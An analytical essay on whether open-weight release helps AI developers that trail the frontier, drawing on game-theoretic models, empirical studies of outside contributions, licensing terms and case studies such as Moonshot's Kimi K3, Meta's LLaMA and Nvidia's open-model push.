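# Open release as a strategy for AI developers that are behind, and whether its advantage lasts

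## Open release and what it means to be behind

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders use it through a service. The strongest models are mostly closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models had the four best scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability into one number, and open models had the next four. Many companies just behind the leaders, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so it is not obvious why these companies give their models away, or whether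 they gain anything that rivals cannot soon match.

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that predicts what comes next in a text. The weights are the numbers in those calculations that are set by training, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, using vast amounts of text in total. The result is a file, which can be several hundred gigabytes for a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

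Serving, which is separate from training, means running the finished model to answer users' requests, and it takes hardware for as long as people use the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that in July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Anyone who downloads a model's weights pays the cost of serving them, but the developer still bears the cost of training.

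### From closed service to full release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places model releases on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, only the developer uses the model. Next come models that outsiders reach through an app or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests; the report's example is Anthropic's Claude 4. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, without releasing the weights. Models with open weights, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open still. A few developers also publish the training data and code, as the research institute Ai2 does for its OLMo models. NVIDIA falls between these last two groups because it publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*.

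Weights alone are very useful. An organization that has them can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to a specialty, and continue using it after the developer has moved to something newer. But it cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it, because a developer that releases only weights keeps the training data and methods private. A competitor who wants to learn how to train the next model therefore gets much less than the word "open" suggests.

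People often loosely call such models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also written a definition for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. As with software, the developer must also supply the form in which a programmer would prefer to make changes. For a trained model, that means the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

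Few well-known models meet the definition of open-source AI. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite among the systems that do not comply, and Pythia and OLMo among the examples of open-source AI. Some critics find the definition too lax. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that a developer can meet it while keeping the training data secret, even though that data serves as a neural network's source code. Nobody in this dispute thinks that releasing the weights is enough to make a model open source, so "open weight", which Moonshot uses for its own models, is the safer term.

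### Licenses, and why a release is permanent

A model's license sets out how people may use it. Permissive licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow nearly any use, including selling products built on the model. Google, Alibaba and OpenAI have released models under Apache 2.0. Other developers write their own licenses, which reserve some rights.

A developer that releases a model openly can still set conditions on its commercial use, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2 and K3. It released K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The K3 license is stricter, as Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if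 its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot or its certified partners. The blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The low threshold looks deliberate, because it leaves the model free for nearly everyone except the companies that could take Moonshot's serving business.

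Some licenses also forbid distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It is uncertain how much any of these terms can achieve. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all. If it does not, a license that rests on copyright has little force. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited. A license probably binds a large cloud company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, much better than it binds an anonymous user or a foreign army.

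Recalling a model is harder still. A site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down, but copies remain on other people's machines and anyone can post them again. The developer also cannot correct those copies, and users can train away the safeguards.

A developer that withholds a model can still release it later. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and published the weights nine months later. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a company that regrets a release can only close its next model, and its rivals keep what they learned from the last one.

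### Behind in what?

A trailing developer is one whose best model is less capable than at least one rival's. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time a later model takes to match an earlier one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by looking back to the day a public closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind by this measure. The measure can understate the real lag, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

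Whether Moonshot was behind, and how far, also depended on the task, which a single score doesn't show. In Mozilla's comparison, K3 came first on a test of building web pages but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by a wide margin on professional knowledge work.

Leading developers also release open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss among open models from companies that mainly sell closed ones. A leader risks little by publishing a weaker model while withholding its best one. A developer's decision to publish its best model is harder to explain.

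A developer that is behind in capability can still lead in one channel of distribution. On 3 August 2026, DeepSeek took first place for weekly text requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Google had held that place for 51 weeks. Four weeks later, no DeepSeek model was among the four highest scorers on the Artificial Analysis index. The OpenRouter ranking leaves out everyone who uses a company's own app, so it does not show that DeepSeek was the most used developer in the world.

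A developer that is behind in capability can also be ahead on price or well funded. RedMonk puts K3 at roughly a third of the cost of Fable 5. Meta has published models that trailed the frontier while its advertising business brought in the money to train more. A developer may lack capability, customers or cash, and open release may solve one of these problems without helping with the others.

### What would make an advantage last

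A lasting advantage is a benefit over rivals that remains after they have had the chance to copy or counter its source. Even a small lead is lasting if it survives a determined attempt to copy it, whereas a lead that has stood for two years may prove fragile because nobody has tried.

Management scholars have a standard test for whether an advantage will last. In *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (2000, a reprint of a 1991 article), Barney sets four conditions for a resource the firm controls, such as a patent, a brand or a skilled team. The resource must be valuable, so that the firm does better with it than without it. It must be rare among competitors and hard to imitate. It must also have no substitutes that would let rivals reach the same result another way.

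Published weights, almost by definition, fail most of the conditions for a lasting advantage. They may well be valuable to the firm that made them, but any competitor can download the same file, and another open model of similar strength will often serve as a substitute. Releasing weights is also common: 51% of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks are open in some way. A company that already has a good model may be able to copy the strategy simply by deciding to release it. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts at a 2025 conference, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the strongest open-weight model from the United States.

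If open release gives a lasting advantage, the advantage must lie in something that release strengthens and rivals cannot download. Candidates include programmers' habits, a serving business and chip sales. Even that may not be enough. *The RBV*, a review of criticisms of the resource-based view of the firm, includes a condition from Barney's later work that the firm also needs an organization able to use the resource. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot had customers but lacked the machines to serve them.

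### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for open release tend to slide between three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the developer does better by releasing the model than by keeping it closed. This can be true even if the developer never gets any closer to the frontier. NVIDIA, for example, sells the hardware that models run on, so a free model that increases hardware sales can pay for itself whether NVIDIA is the third-best developer or the tenth.

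A different claim is that release narrows the capability gap, but a shrinking gap does not prove that release caused it. The gap between leading open and closed models did narrow in the year after January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but this might have happened because the trailing developers trained better models or distilled the leaders' models, and they could have done either without any release. Showing that release narrowed the gap would require evidence that outsiders' use and improvement of the model helped its developer more than the published weights helped the developers ahead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes models of an R&D race, in which developers choose how open to be while they are still building, from the choice of whether to release a finished model. Openness during development can change who finishes first, while publishing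 a finished model can affect only later models.

The most ambitious claim is that release gives a lasting edge, and it does not follow from either of the others. Suppose two trailing developers have equally good models, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both stay closed, each earns 2. If only one releases, users move to the free model, and its developer earns 3 from the services around it while the other earns nothing. If both release, each earns 1. Releasing is therefore each developer's best move whatever the other does, since it earns 3 rather than 2 if the other stays closed and 1 rather than 0 if the other releases. But when both release, neither has an edge over the other, and both earn less than if they had stayed closed. The example leaves open whether either has gained on the leader.

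Real payoffs may be very different from these, but a trailing developer's decision to publish shows at most that it expected to do better by publishing.

### A short timeline

- **February 2023.** Meta releases LLaMA, the first entry in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models. Llama 2 follows in July.
- **January 2025.** DeepSeek releases R1, which performs comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks. Late in the month investors briefly cut more than half a trillion dollars from NVIDIA's market value.
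- **August 2025.** OpenAI releases gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight models since GPT-2.
- **April 2026.** Meta launches Muse Spark across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp without publishing the weights, its first closed model.
- **July 2026.** Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, under its more restrictive license.

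## Why release can pay for a developer that is behind

A developer that publishes a model's weights helps both itself and its rivals. Outsiders may find uses and faults that its own staff missed, and good researchers may want to work there. But every competitor can also download the weights and study them. Release is worthwhile if it helps the developer more than it helps its rivals, and that may depend on whether the developer is at the frontier or well behind it.

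In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model this trade-off as a mathematical game, in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices. They conclude that weaker developers tend to have more reason than leaders to open their models. The reasoning is sound, but it concerns narrowing a gap, which is much easier than closing one, and the evidence only partly supports its assumptions.

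### A race in which relative position counts

In the game, several developers each choose whether to release their model or keep it closed. A developer's final position stands for its scientific progress and has three parts. The baseline is where its own research would take it if nobody released anything. The community gain is what it adds by releasing, which includes outsiders' bug fixes and extensions, and also a better reputation that helps it recruit. Spillovers are what it picks up from rivals' releases. In short:

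- Position = baseline + own community gain (if it releases) + spillovers from each rival that releases.
- Payoff = own position − the best rival's position.

A developer's payoff depends on how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival, so a developer that advances by 5 points is no better off if that rival also advances by 5. The payoff does not include money.

If everyone else's choices stay fixed, releasing raises a developer's own position by its community gain and also raises its rivals' positions. Among the rivals, only the best-placed one affects the developer's payoff, so the developer does better by releasing when its community gain exceeds the rise it causes in the best rival's position. The best rival after the release may be a different company from the best rival before it.

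A developer's own baseline doesn't affect this comparison. If a company with a baseline of 85 and one with a baseline of 60 have the same community gains and spillovers, the result is the same for both. Being behind is therefore a reason to release only if the leaders would learn less from a weaker model.

Mladenovic and colleagues state that assumption explicitly. In their Corollary 2, every developer starts out closed, and the condition for one of them to switch to open release is that its gain from the community outweighs the benefit to the best of the others. They argue that a late or weak developer meets this condition more easily, because leaders who are far ahead learn little from its release, while it can still gain from contributions and reputation.

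### Three developers, worked through

In an invented example, developer A leads with a baseline of 100 points, B has 97 and C has 85. Each would get a community gain of 5 from releasing its model. C's release would be worth 1 point to A and 2 to B, and B's would be worth 4 to A and 3 to C. A's release would be worth the most, 8 to B and 10 to C, because A has the best model.

| Who releases | A's position | B's position | C's position | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
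|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 97 | 85 | +3 | −3 | −15 |
| C only | 101 | 99 | 90 | +2 | −2 | −11 |
| B and C | 105 | 104 | 93 | +1 | −1 | −12 |
| All three | 110 | 112 | 103 | −2 | +2 | −9 |

If C alone releases, it rises to 90 and A rises to 101, so C's deficit falls from 15 to 11. The release also gives B 2 points, but this doesn't change C's deficit, because B is still behind A. B then has a reason to release too, since doing so adds 5 to its own position and only 4 to A's. A stays closed because releasing would add 5 to its own position and 8 to B's, which would put B ahead of A.

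With B and C open and A closed, A is at 105, B at 104 and C at 93. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can gain by switching on its own. C would trail by 16 instead of 12 if it closed its model again, and B would trail by 2 instead of 1 if it closed its own.

With these numbers nobody even has to guess what the others will do. B and C each give any single rival less than their own gain of 5, so they do better open whatever happens, while A gives every rival more than 5 and does better closed. (The paper's Corollary 1 is a general version of this shortcut, but its subscripts appear the wrong way round in print, so that it compares a developer's community gain with what it receives from rivals instead of what it gives them.)

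C still trails by 12 points, one more than when it was the only open developer, because B's release helped A more than it helped C.

Release can benefit a trailing developer without putting it ahead. C benefits if its community gain exceeds 1 point, the amount A learns from the release. To pass A by releasing alone, C would need a gain of more than 16, which is that 1 point plus the original gap of 15. B is only 3 points behind, but A learns more from B's release, so B would need a gain of more than 7. Concluding from a trailing developer's releases that it is on course to lead therefore requires evidence that its gain exceeds the higher threshold.

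A release by A would help C most, but C cannot make that happen. If all three released, C's deficit would fall to 9. The sum of the three positions, which Mladenovic and colleagues use to measure the benefit to society, would be 325, compared with 302 when A stays closed. But A would drop to second place, so it has no reason to release.

In another version of the game, developers can release part of what they have. The authors give open weights as an example. Suppose C's release were worth 9 to B instead of 2, perhaps because the two build similar systems. A full release would then lift B to 106, past A, and leave C 16 behind, which is worse than staying closed. C would do best to release three-eighths of what it has, which would bring B exactly level with A and cut C's deficit to 13.5.

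The game probably understates the case for trailing developers to publish weights. In the game, releasing half as much brings half the community gain and half the spillovers. A real developer can publish the weights, which are what users mostly want, and keep the training data and code, which would be more useful to a rival. This may bring most of the community gain with few of the spillovers.

With three developers, anyone can check all eight combinations of release decisions by hand. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that, in general, determining whether an equilibrium exists in which at least one developer releases is NP-hard, so no known method does this quickly for every large case. The result matters little for a race among a few companies, because the proof relies on releases that set some rivals back and standard optimization software can handle small cases.

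### How much outsiders contribute

The argument depends on a significant gain from the community, and the most direct evidence on this is discouraging. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with a similar number of AI models on Hugging Face. Of the people who had made changes to models published by organizations, about 80% belonged to the publishing organization and 19% worked for Hugging Face, which leaves about 1% from outside. For ordinary software, they cite an earlier finding that outsiders made 56.7% of the changes to open-source projects owned by companies. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts changes, but that is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

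Ye and Zhou also interviewed ten practitioners who had worked on both software and models. The interviewees gave convincing reasons why outsiders adapt a released model to their own needs but seldom send anything back. Programmers can divide software into pieces, work on them separately, and see which lines a bug fix changed. A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts together, so nobody can read a change in them as they would a change in code. One interviewee pointed out that a company also cannot assign different layers of the network to independent groups. Testing an improvement may take a large cluster of chips, and another interviewee's company had invested over $500 million in the previous year, 70% of it in computation. The training data is often private as well.

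Outsiders do discuss the models, though. Only 9% of the people in the discussions attached to organizations' models belonged to the organization itself. On GitHub, the largest share of messages were bug reports (43%), followed by suggestions (28%). On Hugging Face, the leading topics were problems in using the model (40%) and reports of how well it performed (22%). A developer that reads these messages learns where its model fails and what people try to do with it, and can use that in training the next one. It gains this feedback even if no outsider modifies the weights, but the messages are public, so a rival can read them too.

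A developer may also gain from outside research, and counting changes on Hugging Face would miss most of it. The economist Habibi looked for this gain in the response to LLaMA, which Meta made available to researchers on 24 February 2023. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares the weekly GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code behind papers on language models with that of about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. Habibi excluded Meta employees and measured each person's activity against their average before the release.

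The language-model researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. It then climbed for several weeks and leveled off. Habibi estimates that activity rose 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and time span.

It is hard to know how much of this LLaMA caused. The field was moving fast in early 2023, and the researchers' activity was already rising somewhat before the release. OpenAI also released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi repeated the analysis on daily data that ended before GPT-4 appeared and still found an increase, though it was smaller, at roughly a third to three-fifths. But Habibi had no data on which researchers used LLaMA, and avoids making a strong causal claim. Contributions to public code rose mainly among academics, with no clear change among researchers in industry.

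Even if LLaMA caused the entire increase, the study shows only that outsiders did more research, not that Meta gained from it. Some of that research clearly produced better models. Habibi mentions two that outsiders built on LLaMA, MathCoder and WizardCoder. According to their own documentation, each came close to GPT-4 or slightly passed it on one test, MathCoder in mathematics and WizardCoder in programming. Meta could learn from this work, but so could OpenAI and Google. In the game, a published improvement adds to both the community gain and the spillovers, so Meta's payoff rises only by the difference.

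A developer that releases its model probably gains more from outside work on it than rivals do. Outsiders who build on LLaMA write tools and fixes that suit it, and Meta can probably apply them to its next model with less effort than a rival can. None of these studies measured this difference. The benefits of recruitment are easier to keep from rivals, because an engineer who joins the developer cannot also work for them. My guess is that a trailing developer gains more from its community through hiring and feedback than through outside contributions to the model.

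### What the leaders learn

The case for release also depends on the leaders gaining little from it. Often they will, because a leader has probably found for itself most of what a weaker model contains. But a developer that trails overall can still be ahead at something, as Moonshot was at building web pages, and a company short of chips may have found ways to train with less compute. If C's release were worth 6 points to A instead of 1, C would end up 16 points behind and would do better to stay closed.

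The game also leaves out the risk that C's release helps a developer further behind overtake it. If a fourth developer, D, had a baseline of 84 and gained 10 points from the release, it would finish at 94, ahead of C at 90. C's payoff would be the same as without D, because A would still be the best rival. A real company in C's position would care a good deal about being overtaken, since D may be after the same customers and investors.

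Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if openness gives every developer the same algorithms, the main differences left between them are computing power and data. The gaps between developers then narrow, and more of them can work near the frontier. By openness Bostrom mainly meant publishing source code and research, and the paper predates the large language models whose weights companies now release.

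A small developer has a better chance of winning when everyone shares their work. Bostrom expects a group's chance of winning to grow faster than its size when everyone keeps secrets, because each group has to make every discovery itself. If everyone shares, the winner may be whoever adds the last idea to the shared knowledge, and the chance of winning grows roughly in proportion to size. However, a small developer cannot make the field open by releasing its own work, because the leaders hold the most valuable knowledge and can keep it secret.

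Bostrom worried mainly about safety. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test controls for a very advanced system after the rest of it works. If its lead is shorter than that, a less careful developer may overtake it while it does this work. Releases by trailing developers can add to this pressure even if none of them takes the lead. In the three-developer example, B and C together cut A's lead from 3 points to 1, and A still finishes first.

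### The prize, the timing and what developers know

Mladenovic and colleagues describe the race as winner-takes-all, but their payoff also rewards a developer for getting closer to the leader. If only first place had any value, C would gain nothing by cutting its deficit from 15 to 12, and would not care whether it released. Their payoff suits a market in which a developer attracts more customers, staff or investment as it approaches the leader. That probably describes most AI companies today better than winner-takes-all does, though it fits less well with a race to one decisive breakthrough.

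They also assume that every developer knows what each release would be worth to everyone, and they suggest relaxing this assumption in later work. Uncertainty matters more near the frontier. C expects to gain 5 and to give A 1, so it can be badly wrong about both and still be right to release. B also expects to gain 5, but to give A 4. If B actually gains only 3, less than it gives A, then releasing was a mistake, and it cannot take the weights back.

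Another simplification is that a developer's community gain does not depend on who else releases. In practice, outside programmers have limited time. If B and C published similar models and split those programmers' attention, so that each gained 2.5 instead of 5, C would still do better by releasing its model, but B would do better by keeping its model closed. Crowding most affects the developers that have the most to give away.

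The game also has only one round, while real developers release model after model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses two periods, and a developer's openness in the first helps determine whether it wins the second. A longer race could favor release if users' feedback makes each new model better than the last, but it could also more than cancel the benefit. Suppose that after B and C have released, A's own research adds another 10 points and C's adds 5, because A has more compute. C's deficit then grows from 12 to 17, which is larger than it was before any release.

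### When the developer could sell access instead

A developer that releases its model gives up some of the revenue it could earn by keeping the model closed and charging customers to use it. Habibi's theory includes this loss in the release decision of a firm whose model is at least as good as the best open one. The firm uses the model in its own products, and other companies could use it in theirs.

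If the firm releases its model, the other companies use it for free, and the computing they put into adapting it improves the model, which benefits the firm through its own products. If the firm stays closed, it can charge for access, but only its own work improves the model. Companies that refuse to pay use the open alternative and improve that instead. In Habibi's analysis, a closed firm even sets its price below the level that would earn the most right away, to keep customers from strengthening the free competitor.

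The firm releases its model if its lead over the best open model is below a threshold, since few customers would pay much for something slightly better than a free product. If the lead is larger, the firm keeps its model closed. This reason for release differs from the one in the race game, where a weak developer releases because the leaders can learn little from it.

Habibi's theory adds a condition that the race game lacks: release brings contributions only if the model is at least as good as the best open one. A worse model would not change what outside companies use. The developer with the most reason to release is therefore one whose model trails the closed leaders but matches or slightly beats the other open models.

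The theory depends on outsiders as heavily as the game does. If they contribute little enough, the firm never releases, even when its lead is tiny. Ye and Zhou's figure of 1% does not settle whether outsiders contribute enough, because in Habibi's theory they improve the model through the computing they use on it, which need not change the original files. Still, if the true contribution is small, the many releases since 2023 must have some other explanation, such as selling related products and services.

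Willingness to release also depends on a firm's size, which Habibi measures as its share of all the products that could use a language model. Habibi finds that willingness first rises with size and then falls. A small firm has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to sell access. A very large firm does so much of the work itself that outsiders' help adds little. Firms in between have the most to gain. Habibi suggests that even the biggest technology companies are in this middle range, because language models have so many uses. Microsoft's patent applications on generating language, for instance, covered only 12% of the technical categories that appear in such applications, and IBM's covered 25%. The finding comes from a numerical simulation with illustrative values, so it is informative about the general pattern but not about the exact size at which willingness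 peaks.

This account fits Meta in 2023, which had many products that could use a language model. It fits Moonshot poorly, because Habibi's theory assumes that a released model brings in no fees, while Moonshot, a start-up, publishes its weights and also sells access to the same models.

*Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion about weaker firms in ordinary software. It analyzes two companies that sell software together with services such as support. Each chooses which parts of its program to open, and then both set prices. The company with the lower-quality product is generally more willing to open something. When it chooses first, its users' improvements can even lift its product above the rival's, which never happens when the stronger company chooses first. So in theory a weaker company can overtake a stronger one through openness, but only if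 users improve the product itself, as they often do with software and rarely do with a model's weights.

### What developers did before 2025

Habibi also checked whether developers behave as the theory predicts, using 86 models from a catalog kept by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. All 86 have scores on MMLU, a multi-subject test of knowledge and understanding on which random guessing scores 25 out of 100. Habibi calculated each model's lead over the best open model available when it came out, and estimated how the chance of open release varied with that lead.

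A model whose lead over the free alternative was 10 points larger was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, the model's score itself made almost no difference. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to release their models than others. Among them, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than the rest, which is consistent with the rising part of the upside-down U. Start-ups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere kept most of their models closed, though Cohere was never at the frontier.

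Both theories predict this pattern, but it does not show that a small lead causes release. A company that plans from the start to sell access has more reason to spend heavily on a model that beats the free ones, so the plan may explain the lead. The sample may also be lopsided, because developers report MMLU scores for only some models.

Another problem with applying the result to trailing developers is that Habibi measured how far each model was ahead of the best open one, not how far it was behind the best model of any kind. When closed models led by a wide margin, a model could be well behind the frontier and still far better than any open one. By Habibi's measure, its developer would have a strong reason to keep it closed.

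All of Habibi's data predate 2025, and Habibi collected the records of papers and patents in January and February 2024, when Meta was the most prominent company giving away large models. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi models came later, so the estimates cannot show whether the same pattern held after Chinese start-ups began publishing models close to the frontier.

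## What a developer earns from a model it gives away

The race between A, B and C left out money. The fees a real developer gives up by releasing its model depend mostly on how much it was earning.

Suppose that an invented leading company earns $20 billion a year by selling access to its model, and an invented trailing developer earns $0.3 billion. The smaller figure is about the annual rate that Moonshot had reached in June 2026, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Suppose also that release costs each company 30% of this income, because some customers start running the model themselves or buy it from another host, but brings in $0.5 billion from other sources.

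| | Leader | Trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model income before release | $20 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Model income lost | $6 billion | $0.09 billion |
| Other income gained | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Net result | −$5.5 billion | +$0.41 billion |

Release pays for any company that earns less than about $1.67 billion from its model, since 30% of that is $0.5 billion. This calculation doesn't depend on the model's quality, so a leader with hardly any paying customers would gain from release, and a trailing developer with a large sales business would lose. But better models usually sell better, so the companies below the threshold are mostly trailing ones.

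A leader's model would probably attract more outside income than a weaker one, but the leader would need $6 billion to break even, twelve times the amount in the example. The 30% loss may also be too low for the leader, because its customers pay for something they cannot get elsewhere and could get from any host after a release. A trailing developer's customers have stayed even though they can often find a similar open model already.

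The $0.5 billion could come from a product sold alongside the model or from other companies that run the model. Less directly, it could come from the programmers, recruits and investors the model attracts.

### Selling what goes with the model

Joel Spolsky, a programmer who ran a small software company, explained in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V* why profit-seeking companies spend money on free software. Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with cars and gasoline. A company therefore does best when the complements of its product cost as little as possible. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting business, and companies that spend less on software have more to spend on consultants. It therefore made sense for IBM to pay programmers to work on software it could not sell.

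Spolsky also applied the argument to Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web. Netscape originally planned to spread the browser cheaply and earn money from web server software, which runs websites. In January 1998 it made the browser free and announced that it would publish the source code. By then Microsoft was including a browser with Windows and web server software with Windows NT, and the most popular web server, Apache, was free. Netscape had little else to sell that customers could not get for free, and AOL agreed to buy the company that November.

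The code eventually became the basis of Firefox, which earned most of its money from search engines that paid to be its default. But Firefox wasn't released until 2004, and the income went to Mozilla.

Giving away Android worked out much better for Google. It has let phone makers use the operating system for free since 2008, but kept its search engine, app store, maps and email proprietary. A phone maker that wanted the app store had to install Google's search app too. Amazon released its Fire Phone without Google's apps in 2014, took a $170 million charge, mostly for unsold phones and related costs, and dropped the phone the next year. A place on phones is worth a lot to a search engine. Evidence in the American antitrust case against Google showed that it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default on iPhones. The strategy has legal limits, though. The European Commission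 fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly for tying its apps together.

A free product can pay for itself if its users also need something that the same company sells and others cannot easily supply. The return depends on how much of the extra demand reaches that company. If a released model led businesses to spend another $10 billion on computing, a chipmaker that received 40% would take in $4 billion, while a cloud company that received 5% would take in $0.5 billion.

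Nvidia is in a good position by this standard, because most advanced AI models run on its chips. It already publishes its own Nemotron models. In August 2026, *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license the model-building technology of the start-up Poolside, hiring more than 100 of its engineers and investing a further $1 billion in the company. The aim was an open-weight model that could compete with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. The article appeared in the Global Times, which belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in portraying Nvidia as under pressure. But it also quotes the analyst Chen Jing's commercial explanation that people need more chips to train and run models as models spread, and this is hard to fault.

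The $6 billion license fee is also small for a company of Nvidia's size. If Nvidia keeps about 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips, it needs around $8.6 billion in extra sales to recover the fee. That is less than 7% of its fiscal 2025 sales.

In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, 25 companies and organizations argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. They do not mention chip sales, but they ask policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and much of the money for that would presumably be spent on Nvidia's products. Several other signers also sell complements to open models. Dell makes servers, for instance, and Microsoft rents out computers through its cloud. These interests explain why such different companies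 agree on the arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

One likely reason Nvidia pays for a free model, when DeepSeek and Moonshot already provide strong ones, is that Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on domestic processors. A free model that runs well on a competitor's chips increases that competitor's sales, so Nvidia has reason to want a popular open model that its own engineers have tuned for its hardware.

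Alibaba's case is weaker. It publishes the Qwen models and rents out computers through its cloud business, but a company that adopts Qwen can rent computers from another provider just as easily as from Alibaba. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service. Airbnb later told Fortune that it ran its Chinese models through approved service providers in the United States, an arrangement that earns Alibaba's cloud business nothing.

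A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained in the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* that the Qwen team had concentrated too much on benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Alibaba has since looked for a way to earn from its open models directly, rather than by using them to sell something else. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, it intends to ask major users of Qwen3.8-Max for a share of the revenue they make from it.

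### Kimi K3 and other companies' computers

Moonshot had no chips or cloud business to promote, and too few computers to serve its own customers. The shortage began before K3. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepayments to get priority.

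Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own service. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words. By Gordon's figures, K3's output price was much lower than that of Anthropic's Fable ($50), the American model Moonshot was trying to match, but much higher than those of two other Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ($4.40) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ($0.87).

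As it had promised at the launch, Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, after the pause in new subscriptions. The file is 1.56 terabytes. Holding it in memory requires a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, and processing requests takes still more memory. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters report, cites analysts who expect few customers to run K3 on their own machines because of these hardware requirements. Letting companies use K3 internally for free therefore costs Moonshot little.

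Other companies could now serve the customers Moonshot had turned away. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that by publishing the weights a developer can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. By late August more than ten companies offered K3, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成* ("Kimi asks Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% share") on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Many of them ran it on their own chips instead of passing requests to Moonshot. Together AI, for example, sells reserved capacity on Kimi models with guaranteed 99% uptime, which is much the same thing Moonshot's business customers had been trying to buy in the spring.

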